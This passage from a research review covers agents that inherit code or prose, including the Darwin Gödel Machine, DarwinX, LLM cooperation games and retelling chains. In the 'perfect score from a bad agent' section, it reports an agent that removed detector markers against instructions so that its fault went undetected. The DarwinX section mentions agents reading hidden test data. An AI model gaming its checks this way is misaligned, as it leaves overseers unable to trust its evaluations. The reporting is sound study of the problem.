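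They don't report a controlled comparison between the earlier agent and the later ones, which also had a complete log. The improvement could therefore have come from the code, the log, or checking one against the other.

### The log as a check on memory

Fox and colleagues' experiments suggest that the log accounts for much of the improvement. They tested GPT-5.5 on the 25 games with and without the log. In some runs, after every call, they also deleted everything the agent had saved in its folder. The table shows the average score in per cent.

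| Agent's own files | With the log | Without the log |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 41.2 | 24.0 |
| Deleted after every call | 40.7 | 19.9 |

Losing its own scripts and notes lowered the agent's score by about four points without the log, but hardly at all with it. Agents without the log also used 30.3 per cent of their tool calls to write files, compared with 4.6 per cent for agents with it. In m0r0 the agent scored 100 per cent in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2 per cent without it.

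These agents could still have some earlier turns in their context, so deleting their files didn't erase everything they knew. Wu and colleagues' agents started afresh at each call and probably depended more on their files. Still, the experiment supports Wu and colleagues' explanation that agents could abandon scripts without much loss because they could work out the contents again from the log.

The log is useful only if the agent can search it efficiently. When GPT-5.5 could only read files, it scored 23.1 per cent, no better than without the log. A text-search tool raised this to 27.2 per cent, and Python raised it to 38.3 per cent. Code was therefore useful here largely because it helped the agent read an exact record, and short-lived scripts are enough for that.

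The log can also help an agent across separate games. Fox and colleagues had GPT-5.6 play five games in a row of NetHack, where death ends the game for good. Agents with a log of all their earlier attempts averaged a best result of 24.5 per cent on a scale of progress, compared with 13.5 per cent for agents that had only their own notes.

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested more directly whether agents should keep their understanding of a game as text or as code. All of his agents could run Python. One version had to maintain a written description of the game, and another also had to maintain a program that simulated it. With GPT-5.5, the version with only a written description scored higher at both levels of reasoning effort he tried.

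Another version had to make its program reproduce every recorded observation exactly. It came first with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, sometimes by a small margin, but used considerably more resources. It also had ready-made templates and prompts to simplify its code, so the replay check may not fully explain its lead. The results still suggest that putting a belief into code helps mainly when the agent then tests the code against what happened. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model he tried, cleared every level without this at its highest effort, working from a written description and taking 41 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline.

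### How far the file-tracing results extend

Wu and colleagues' seven runs differ in model, prompt, limit on moves per turn and mode of play, and the researchers don't attribute differences between runs to any single cause. Only the Opus 5 runs reused code across levels. This might reflect a stronger model, but those runs also passed the most levels and so had the most opportunities to reuse code. R1 went through 107 level changes without reusing any scripts, so lack of opportunity can't fully explain its result. The patterns that appear in every run, such as frequent abandonment and growing notes, are better supported than any ranking of the models.

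Forgetting also did the agent unusually little harm in these games. The log was complete, the agent lost no points for rereading it, and cleared levels never came back. An agent that handles Harlow's invoices every month would have more reason to keep a working script. If its company had deleted the old invoices, the agent might also be unable to recreate the script.

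## Selection on inherited code: agents that rewrite their own programs

The agents in the puzzle games wrote new scripts for almost every level, but the harness that ran them stayed the same. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), coding agents inherit the harness itself. They edit the Python code that runs them, and the edited copies become the next generation.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. The Gödel machine rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement. Nobody can produce such proofs for a practical AI agent, so the DGM tests each change on programming tasks instead. The underlying model's weights stay fixed.

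### From parent to child

The first agent had two tools. One ran commands, and the other could view or overwrite a whole file but not part of one. The DGM then produced 80 more agents, each in the same way:

1. The software picks a parent from the archive, which holds every earlier agent that still works.
2. A separate model, o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement.
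3. The parent makes this change in a copy of its own code. The copy is the child.
4. The software tests the child on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents face 200 tasks.
5. A child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

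where α is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half its tasks and has nine children gets a weight of 0.050. A childless agent that solves only 20 per cent gets 0.047, so the search keeps returning to weak agents that it has hardly explored. The agents can't edit this rule, because it is outside their own code.

### What 80 generations of edits achieved

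On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the test tasks, up from 20.0 per cent for the first agent. The best open-source agent designed by people, running on the same model, solved 51.0 per cent of the same tasks. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

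The Polyglot winner scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The score probably fell because a long search favours agents that happen to suit the test tasks or were lucky on them. The SWE-bench score may also be too high, because it comes from tasks that guided the search.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran weaker versions of the system:

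| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot, 50 tasks (%) | Children that could still edit code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 | 51.3 |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 | – |
| The first agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 | 32.5 |
| The latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 | 32.5 |

The last version, which has no archive, made almost no progress. The version in which the first agent makes every change tests whether later agents are better at improving agents, and the results suggest they are. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because ten points on Polyglot is five tasks. The full system averaged 40.7 per cent over three Polyglot runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but the researchers report no such repeats for the other versions. The full system's SWE-bench run also cost about $22,000, against about $10,000 for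 each of the last two versions.

### Building on an exact copy

One edit in the best agent's ancestry let the viewing tool show a chosen range of lines. A later edit added a command that replaces a single passage in a file and fails if the passage is missing or occurs more than once. The agent with this command, number 24, became the ancestor of many later ones. Identifiers in the published code, calculated from each file's contents, show that the second edit started from exactly the file the first had produced. Because the first improvement was already in that file, the model didn't need a memory of it and didn't have to produce it again.

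The software can also run any ancestor again. In the best agent's line, scores twice fell below the parent's, at rounds 4 and 56, and later recovered. If they had not recovered, the search could have gone back to the earlier agent and tried something else. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) explains that searches that follow a single line often stall because early choices restrict later edits or fixing one group of tasks breaks another.

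Much of what the DGM copies this way is prose, since a harness contains the model's instructions and tool descriptions. One edit makes the agent retry when its first attempt changes nothing or only test files, and adds a sentence to the prompt explaining why.

As in Voyager's library, exact copying also preserves mistakes. In simplified form, that edit recognises test files like this:

```python
def is_test_file(path):
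    return (path.startswith("tests/")
            or path.startswith("test_")
            or path.endswith("_test.py"))
```

This works for Django and Sphinx, which keep their tests in a top-level folder called `tests`. All of the first 60 test tasks come from these two projects. Astropy, an astronomy library that appears only among the other 140 tasks, keeps tests in folders such as `astropy/table/tests/`, and the function wrongly treats those as ordinary source files. Most agents never reached the Astropy tasks, so the error couldn't lower their scores.

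### Changes with a purpose

Random changes to the characters of a program usually break it, whereas a language model can make changes that fit the rest of the code. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces the use of models as "intelligent mutation operators" to earlier work called Evolution through Large Models. The replacement command, for example, needed a new function, a new entry in the list of commands, new inputs, a new description for the model and a changed check on file paths, all of which had to agree. Random changes would almost never produce this combination, but the parent made all the changes in one edit and wrote tests for them.

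The model also makes each change in response to the log of a failed task, which makes the process more Lamarckian than Darwinian. Even so, nearly half of the DGM's children could no longer edit code, so the system still depended on testing to remove bad changes.

### The same code with another model

To test whether the edits would help other models or only compensated for the habits of one, Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the unchanged code with different models. The harness that had evolved on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised o3-mini's score on that benchmark from 23.0 to 33.0 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent.

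The harness evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini transferred much less well, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0 to 33.3 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues count this as further evidence that the improvements are general, but gains of about one point could easily be due to chance.

### A perfect score from a bad agent

In a separate experiment, the researchers used the DGM to address a fault in which the model sometimes made up a tool's result during long tasks instead of using the tool. Each agent's score depended on a detector that checked for certain markers produced by the agent's own code. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 through genuine changes. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two edits by removing the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them. The fault remained, but the detector could no longer detect it.

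The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that such cheating was more common when they left it visible. Exact inheritance makes the problem worse, because descendants receive a trick like this as reliably as a real improvement.

Lo and Zhao cite this case as an example of a result in their model of adaptation. In their main numerical example, the best probability of choosing the first action changes from 0.4 to 0.6, and only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new way. They calculate how long it takes to remove 99 per cent of the growth lost to outdated behaviour:

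| How the population adapts | Generations |
|---|---|
| Selection among fixed behaviours (Darwinian) | 145 |
| Inherited learning that closes a tenth of the remaining gap each generation (Lamarckian) | 22 |
| The same, plus one self-made variant per generation (agent-directed) | 6.2 |
| The same, with the best of ten variants | 3.9 |

Suppose the evaluator wrongly treats 0.55 as the best value. The agents approach 0.55 just as fast as they would have approached 0.6, and with more variants they get there sooner. Their true loss of growth never falls to zero, even though, with one variant per generation, the error the evaluator measures eventually shrinks by about 56 per cent each generation.

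In the model, the population still recovers, because a few individuals had the right behaviour from the start and the real environment determines who leaves descendants. But with these numbers the population's true loss shrinks by only about 1 per cent per generation. The DGM has no equivalent safeguard, since the same benchmark guides the edits and determines which agents are likely to have children. The benchmark score is therefore not enough, which is why Lo and Zhao call for independent evaluation.

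### When luck hides an improvement

Lo and Zhao assume that the evaluator always identifies the variant closest to its target. Real tests of agents are much less reliable. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that an unchanged agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they counted. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at the setting meant to make a model's output most predictable.

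Suppose an edit makes a child truly one point better than its parent. If each score on all 500 tasks has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the child will score lower than the parent about a third of the time. Most of the DGM's working agents were tested on no more than 60 tasks, which makes the comparison close to a coin toss. Selection can therefore miss a real improvement, even though the child's code preserves it exactly. It can also favor a useless edit that got a lucky score, producing extra descendants that inherit the edit without being any better for it.

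Repeating the tests helps, but it is expensive. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) that detecting a two-point gain takes about 9 runs and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36. Testing one DGM agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so 36 runs would have cost about $12,600 per agent, and 60 tasks would still have been too few.

### DarwinX

Zhang, Dai and colleagues at Salesforce (2026) built their system around this difficulty in *DarwinX*. They evolved the harness of the company's agent, Monet, while keeping the model fixed. The harness includes written skills and prompts as well as code.

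DarwinX runs each agent several times on each task. If Δ is the change in success rate on a task from parent to child, then

g = sum of all Δ, and R = sum of the losses alone

A child can enter the search if g is positive and R is no more than a small tolerance. For example, a child that rises from 0 to 3 successes out of 3 on one task and falls from 3 to 2 on another has g = 2/3 and R = 1/3. The rule limits how much a child can lose on some tasks while gaining on others, since an average score would not show those losses.

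Three runs can easily mislead, since an agent with a two-in-three chance of solving a task will pass all three about 30 per cent of the time. DarwinX therefore lets a promising child agent influence the search only after retesting it on tasks its lineage had already solved. On one benchmark, it also ran such children five times on the full set of tasks. Agents that fail remain in the archive, and the system can try to merge edits from branches that are good at different things.

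The table shows success rates before and after. The first two benchmarks consist of command-line tasks, and the third consists of tasks in web applications.

| Benchmark | Model | Original harness (%) | Evolved harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, the same 89 tasks as in the search | GPT-5.5 | 75.5 | 83.2 |
| TerminalWorld, 41 new tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.0 | 68.3 |
| WebArena-Infinity, 1,260 new tasks | GPT-5.5 | 43.5 | 93.0 |

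The TerminalWorld result is weak. On the tasks used for the search, the score rose from 50.5 to 100 per cent, but on new tasks the number solved rose from 25 to 28 out of 41, which could well be chance (p = 0.45). Another version of Monet, which had not evolved on TerminalWorld, also solved 28 of the new tasks.

The gain on WebArena-Infinity is far too large to be luck, though Monet was originally a coding agent and had plenty of room to improve at browser tasks. These figures count a run as a failure if the agent cheated, for instance by reading hidden test data. Runs with cheating fell from 293 to 17. Selection reduced cheating here, whereas it rewarded cheating in the DGM experiment. Zhang, Dai and colleagues caution that built-in restrictions may have contributed to the drop along with the evolved changes.

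On Terminal-Bench, the evolved harness had seven new skills. These were procedures for working out what a task requires and checking the result before finishing, and none added subject knowledge. Much of what the search kept was advice, although it could have changed any part of the program.

### Choosing parents, tests and budgets

Later studies question whether parents should be chosen by their high scores. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared agents in four groups by how much their children improved. The highest scorer did not produce the largest average improvement in any group. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a successor to the DGM, rates an agent by the results of all its descendants, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). This also bases the rating on more runs, so one lucky score matters less.

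Two other successors change parts of the loop that the DGM held fixed. In *Hyperagents* (2026), agents can also edit the procedure that proposes and makes improvements, and they work on tasks other than programming. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) also lets the evaluators evolve, on the grounds that a fixed test encourages cheating and stops being useful once agents master it. A new evaluator must first pass a check against known correct answers, so agents and evaluators can't simply come to agree with each other.

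Wang, Wang and colleagues tested four methods, including the one from *Hyperagents*, with two harnesses on two benchmarks. They ran each original and evolved agent eight times. Average success rose in 11 of the 16 cases, but all 16 evolved agents lost some tasks that the original had solved at least once. In one case, the average rose by 5.2 points while the agent gained 13 tasks and lost 10. Some of these changes must be noise, because an agent with a 10 per cent chance of solving a task will fail all eight times in 43 per cent of cases. The researchers also found that stricter rules for admitting child agents can discard useful ones, so tightening the rules isn't enough to deal with the noise.

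All this testing uses computing power that could go into the tasks themselves. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared these two uses of computing power on similar budgets. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, evolving a harness did no better than simple ways of using more computation on each task, and the evolved harnesses carried over poorly to new tasks. But evolving a harness for the particular task beat the comparison method by 80 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11 per cent on another set of games. DarwinX beat a different harness that ran at a higher effort setting on Terminal-Bench, 83.2 to 78.0 per cent, but that comparison leaves out the computation used in the search.

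Some newer systems also pass on an account of the search. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), each generation inherits the complete source code and a set of "evolution notes".

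## Selection on strategies written in prose

A child in the Darwin Gödel Machine starts as an exact copy of its parent, and the parent then edits the copy. Agents can also inherit more loosely, by reading what successful predecessors wrote and writing their own version. A population of these agents may change because some strategies leave more successors than others, or because the model that rewrites the strategies tends to write certain kinds of text. Either cause can produce the same trend, so an experiment has to distinguish between them.

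### A game of giving

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied this kind of inheritance with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, all of which are now old models. Twelve agents running on the same model each start with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, the software pairs them as donors and recipients. A donor gives up as much as it likes, and the recipient gets twice that amount. Agents alternate between the two roles, and the pairings prevent them from repaying a partner directly.

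Generosity can therefore benefit a donor only through reputation. Before deciding, a donor sees what share of its resources the recipient last gave away, what that recipient's partner had given in the round before, and so on for up to three steps. Agents finish with an average of 30,720 units if every donor gives everything, and with 10 each if nobody gives. But each agent does best by keeping its own units while the others give.

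After the game, the richer half survives. Six newcomers join, and each reads the survivors' strategies and final scores and is told to modify this advice into a strategy of its own. The process runs for ten generations. In a variant, donors may also punish a recipient by spending some units to take twice as many from the recipient.

The table combines results from five runs per model. The sizes of the final averages come from the plots in the short version that Vallinder and Hughes (2025) published under the same title. The changes in donations come from each model's best run.

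| Model | Average final resources in the best runs | Change in average donation per generation (%) | Encounters with punishment, where allowed (%) | Effect of allowing punishment on resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | thousands | +4.35 | 0.06 | rose |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | hundreds | +1.23 | 14.29 | fell sharply |
| GPT-4o | tens | −1.65 | 1.65 | little change |

Gemini agents punished so often that they impoverished one another. Claude agents did better with punishment available, but they used it in only about one encounter in 1,700. Any benefit must have come from the mere possibility of punishment, the extra text in the prompt, or luck in the runs.

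Claude's success was also less consistent than its average suggests. Cooperation grew in three runs and failed in two. First-generation agents gave an average of 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the successful runs, and 44 and 47 per cent in the failures. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society needs a minimum level of initial generosity for cooperation to grow. But even if initial generosity had no effect, the three most generous of five runs would be the three successes one time in ten.

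The strategies grew more elaborate over the generations, especially Claude's. One of its first-generation agents planned to give 40 per cent at first and afterwards the average of the three donations it could see, within limits. A tenth-generation agent opened with 62 per cent and then normally gave

0.76A + 0.19B + 0.05C + 19

per cent, where A is the recipient's last donation and B and C are the two before it in the chain. If it saw donations of 60, 50 and 50 per cent, it would give 76.6 per cent, more than any of them. Agents with this rule push one another's donations up until they reach its cap of 89 per cent. They are also forgiving, since a recipient that gave nothing still gets a quarter of the donor's resources.

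This strategy is written as a sentence, but a programmer could turn nearly all of it into a function. Its rule for the last 14 per cent of rounds is like dead code, because it can never take effect when the agents don't know how long the game lasts. Gemini's strategies stayed vague, with phrases such as "a moderate donation", and GPT-4o's became less generous. One of GPT-4o's tenth-generation agents opened with a donation of 1 per cent.

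### Newer models

No one seems to have rerun this game with current models, but related experiments show that the ranking of companies has not lasted. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Over four generations of models, OpenAI's cooperation rate fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent, while Google's rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent.

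OpenAI's ranking also depends on the model and the game. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do well by cooperating but each gains more in any one round by betraying the other. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of four models.

This experiment also differs in that agents inherited strategies without rewriting them, so a model's tendencies could affect the outcome only through the strategies it wrote at the start. For each of three kinds of prompt, a model wrote 75 strategies in prose (25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral) and then translated them into Python. In a simulated population of 12, agents with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied, and each copy replaced another agent until all 12 had the same attitude.

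Those tendencies mattered a good deal. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned less than half as much as its cooperative ones. When the three attitudes started in equal numbers, aggression took over in 2 per cent of its runs and cooperation in 53 per cent. But when eight of the 12 agents started aggressive and a tenth of all moves went wrong at random, aggression took over in 52 to 77 per cent of runs across the four models and three kinds of prompt, compared with the 67 per cent expected by chance.

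*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini on three other games and found that larger groups did worse. When users copied whichever set-ups earned most, large groups ended up mostly selfish and poor in all three games. In groups of four, competition between groups partly restored cooperation in two of the games. Vallinder and Hughes's societies never competed with one another, so nothing in their experiment directly rewarded a society for its collective wealth.

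### Selection and rewriting in one equation

The Price equation separates the two possible causes of a trend:

W × ΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

As before, z is the trait and w the number of successors. The covariance measures selection, and the last term measures change during transmission.

Suppose half of all lineages carry a trait, such as a rule to give generously in the first round. Carriers (z = 1) leave an average of 1.2 successors, and the others (z = 0) leave 0.8. The average number of successors, W, is then 1, and the covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.1. With exact copying the last term is zero, so the share of carriers rises from 50 to 60 per cent in one generation and eventually approaches 100 per cent.

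Now suppose that successors write their own versions, and 10 per cent of these retellings lose the trait. The last term becomes 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.1) = −0.06, and the share rises only to 54 per cent. If p is the present share and u is the fraction of retellings that lose the trait, the next generation's share is

p′ = 1.2(1 − u)p / (0.8 + 0.4p)

The share stops changing when p = 1 − 3u, which is 70 per cent for u = 0.1.

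| Retellings that lose the trait (%) | Share after one generation (%) | Share in the long run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 100 |
| 10 | 54 | 70 |
| 20 | 48 | 40 |
| 33⅓ | 40 | 0 |

At a loss of one third, carriers leave 1.2 × ⅔ = 0.8 successors that still have the trait, no more than the others leave in total. From there on the trait disappears, although it is just as useful as before. (A similar calculation limits the length of a genome.)

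This limit assumes that no model reinvents the trait, which is reasonable for a long random string but not for a strategy that a model might produce without inheriting it. Suppose there is no selection, so carriers and non-carriers leave equal numbers of successors. Retellings still lose the trait 10 per cent of the time, but they also add it to 30 per cent of the strategies that lack it. The share then rises from 50 to 60 per cent in one generation, as it did under selection with perfect copying.

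Starting the population at a different share would distinguish selection from rewriting. From 90 per cent, selection with exact copying raises the share to 93 per cent, while rewriting without selection lowers it to 84 per cent and, in the long run, to 75 per cent.

Vallinder and Hughes looked at rough versions of both terms in each model's best run. Increasingly generous agents survived in six generations of Claude's run and two of GPT-4o's, which is a sign of selection. But Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that this bias in rewriting could explain at least part of the trend.

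Donations alone can't show whether rewriting makes strategies more generous, because most strategies respond to what others gave. A newcomer may give more than its predecessors only because its partners are more generous. Vallinder and Hughes therefore propose testing new strategies against a fixed set of opponents. This would measure the bias in rewriting, but a population without selection would be needed to measure how much of the trend that bias explains.

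### Retelling without selection

Retelling experiments isolate the transmission term, because every text has exactly one successor. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 steps. At each step, a fresh instance of a model received the previous text with an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. They tested six models, running five chains for each combination of text, instruction and model, and measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts became.

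They describe the results in terms of attractors, values that the texts approach from different starting points. For each property they fit a straight line,

final value = I + s × initial value

and treat a second chain as starting where the first one ended. If s is between −1 and 1, repeating this leads to the value I/(1 − s), which is the attractor's position. Its strength is 1 − s. For example, with I = 3 and s = 0.25, a text that starts at 8 goes to 5 and then 4.25, while one that starts at 0 goes to 3 and then 3.75. Both approach 4, with a strength of 0.75.

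Every condition had an attractor by this definition, so the attractors' strengths are more informative than their existence. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and fell quickly to almost zero. Looser instructions produced a stronger pull, which was strongest for "continue", followed by "take inspiration" and then "rephrase". The end point also depended on the model. For instance, GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini tended to lengthen them.

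A model that retells a text tends to replace unusual wording with wording it finds likely. A likely phrase can enter at any retelling and then usually stays, but an unusual detail has to survive every one. If each retelling has a 0.9 probability of keeping a caveat, and no model reinvents it, only about one in 200 chains of 50 retellings will still have it at the end.

This argument has a mathematical version for a chain of ideal learners. Each learner sees examples produced by the one before it, combines them with its prior beliefs to infer a rule, and produces examples for the next. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) explains that the chain eventually reflects only the learners' prior beliefs, wherever it started. Perez and colleagues prefer not to assume that language models have priors in the sense that people do, and their method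 doesn't require that assumption.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran longer chains with a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. They marked 26 details in a 195-word news story about renovating three libraries. At each of 100 steps, an agent received the story with an instruction to share the important parts with the next agent. On average, 8.8 details survived, and most of the others disappeared in the first 20 steps. The instruction encourages some shortening, as compaction does, and the story shrank to about 50 words.

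The name of the city always survived, and sums of money and quantities usually did, but percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt mostly disappeared within a few steps. This partly supports Petrov and colleagues' view that summaries keep the main story and lose exact values, though some exact values lasted well.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote ten versions of a short text on artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. Their initial assertiveness scores ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. After 100 steps, all ten scored close to 4.4. About a tenth of the original differences remained, which would be a strength of roughly 0.9 on Perez and colleagues' measure. An agent at the end of such a chain could hardly tell from the wording whether a claim began as a guess or an established fact.

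*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that repeated paraphrasing often ends up cycling through the same few versions instead of settling on a single text.

Rewriting has this effect on code too. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models change small programs for an agent on a grid 300 times in a row, and accepted every valid change whether or not it improved the program. In 87 per cent of 150 such chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different program structures and varied only details such as left and right. A conventional method that replaces random parts of a program produced about 143 structures per chain.

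The number of structures depended on the wording of the instruction. Over repeated chains, the model averaged 140 when told to include "exploratory modifications" and 1.7 when told to apply "a small mutation". The number also varied between models, from one in a Claude Sonnet 4 chain to 225 in a GPT-5 Mini chain with reasoning. These were tiny programs in a purpose-built language, so the figures may not carry over to an ordinary codebase. But they do suggest that exact copying protects a lineage from this pull, and that code loses much of that protection when a model keeps rewriting it.

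### Copying instructions or reconstructing them

Theorists of human culture had a similar dispute long before language models. Richard Dawkins proposed that ideas, tunes and skills spread as memes, units of culture that replicate and undergo selection as genes do. One objection is that people copy one another badly. Susan Blackmore answers it in *The Meme Machine* (1999) by distinguishing between copying a product and copying the instructions for making it. Mistakes accumulate if each cook imitates the taste of the last cook's soup, but a cook who copies the recipe can ruin a soup without passing the mistake on to the next cook.

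In his foreword to that book, Dawkins makes the same point with a paper boat. A child who learns to fold it may make a crooked crease, but the next child sees that the crease was meant to be straight and folds it properly, so the mistake isn't passed on.

The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber replies that the next child can do this only by working out what was intended, using knowledge that didn't come from the first child. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), he argues that a chain of very similar items, each causing the next, is not enough to show inheritance. Each item must also get from the one before it the information that makes them similar.

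*Cultural Attractors* (Sperber 2011) offers attractors as an alternative explanation of why culture is stable. People change what they pass on at almost every step, but the changes tend in the same directions. Sperber's example is *Little Red Riding Hood*, which would be simpler if it ended when the wolf eats the child. Someone who heard only that version might not bother to retell it, which would be selection, or might add a happy ending, which would be attraction.

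Gil-White argues in *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)* that critics of memes usually hold replicators to a standard so strict that even genes would fail it. The worked example partly supports him, because a trait can spread and persist in that population even when a tenth of retellings lose it.

Agents can inherit in both of the ways under dispute. A harness that copies a prompt file to a new agent does what Blackmore describes, without error. A newcomer in the giving game reconstructs a strategy from what it reads, much as Sperber describes. Gemini agents started with a "moderate" donation in both the first and tenth generations. This similarity is weak evidence of inheritance, because the first generation had no predecessors to learn from. Claude's weights of 76, 19 and 5 per cent are better evidence if they recur in a later strategy, because a newcomer would be unlikely to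 choose the same three numbers independently.

### Removing selection

The most direct control is to keep the reading and rewriting but choose survivors at random. In the giving game, the researchers would also have to hide or shuffle the scores, or newcomers could still favour the advice of the richest agents. If generosity rose just as much, selection would not be needed to explain the increase.

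Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, included a control of this kind. Twenty agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic problems such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936) for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to each. When an agent went bankrupt, the software picked one of the five most profitable survivors, and the model wrote a variation of that agent's prompt for the replacement.

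Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. One market fined it 500 for a wrong answer, so an agent had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. The other had no fine but charged one unit per token the agent wrote. The neutral condition had no money, and each round the software replaced two randomly chosen agents with rewritten versions of randomly chosen prompts. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts had any information about the payments, so they could not plan for them. The table shows averages over ten runs per condition.

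| Condition | Accuracy in round 1 (%) | Accuracy in round 25 (%) | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37 | 94 | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37 | 10 | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38 | 67 | 310 | 383 |

Selection may not explain the whole rise in accuracy from 37 to 94 per cent. In the neutral condition (last row), which had no selection, accuracy rose by 29 points, apparently because the model tends to write prompts that encourage careful working. This smaller rise could be chance (p = 0.12 after correction for multiple tests). The neutral condition also replaced 2 agents per round, compared with 0.74 in the market with fines, so rewriting had more opportunities to have an effect. Selection did raise accuracy beyond the neutral level (p = 0.04), but there is no clear evidence that it raised the number of tokens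 beyond that level.

In the market that charged for tokens, selection lowered accuracy, whereas rewriting alone appeared to raise it. Final accuracy was 27 points lower than in the first round but 57 points lower than in the neutral condition, so comparing only the first and last rounds would have understated the effect of selection. The family trees are also consistent with selection. In eight of the ten runs with a token charge, all the final agents descended from one founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

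That market favoured prompts such as "You are a silent calculator", and a model that writes out less of its working makes more mistakes. In the Price equation, this appears as a negative covariance between accuracy and the number of successors, although the market did not select on accuracy directly. Selection on inherited prose can thus worsen a trait that no one was selecting against, because each prompt affects several traits at once.

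## A replicating program that carries both code and prose

In most of the lineages described so far, ordinary software copies the code exactly and a model rewrites the prose. This makes it hard to tell whether prose changes more because it is prose or because a model rewrites it. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) puts code and prose into a single text and passes all of it through the same imperfect copying process.

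Hintze, who studies artificial life at Dalarna University in Sweden, mostly used tiny language models, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters. Each generation inherits a text that is both a program and training data. Running the program trains a new model to reproduce the text. The model then writes the text out from memory, one byte (roughly one character) at a time, and the next generation inherits the result. The model chooses each byte partly at random, so it sometimes gets one wrong. The programs ran in a sandbox that kept them off the network and away from their parents' model files, so offspring could inherit only the text.

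The mathematician John von Neumann had proposed this double use of a description for self-reproducing machines. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains how such a machine could evolve. Damage to the parts that build and copy leaves the machine unable to reproduce, but a change to an extra module that plays no role in copying is passed on to its offspring.

### Errors in code and errors in comments

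The first text was 1,791 bytes long and almost all code. Hintze followed it for three generations and had each model write 20 offspring. Of the 60 offspring, 43 were exact copies (14, 15 and 14 per generation). The other 17 all had substituted characters, and none could reproduce. In one case, the error changed the name under which the program saved the new model, so the surrounding software couldn't find it.

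Because no altered text had offspring, this lineage couldn't show whether errors are inherited. Hintze therefore added 1,027 bytes of comments, which are notes in a program that the computer ignores. In one copy, the word "ever" in a comment became "evs.". The program still worked, and all 20 of its offspring had the same error, as did all 20 offspring of one of them. A model this small doesn't encode any rules of English spelling, so it learned the misspelt text as it stood and reproduced the error as reliably as the rest.

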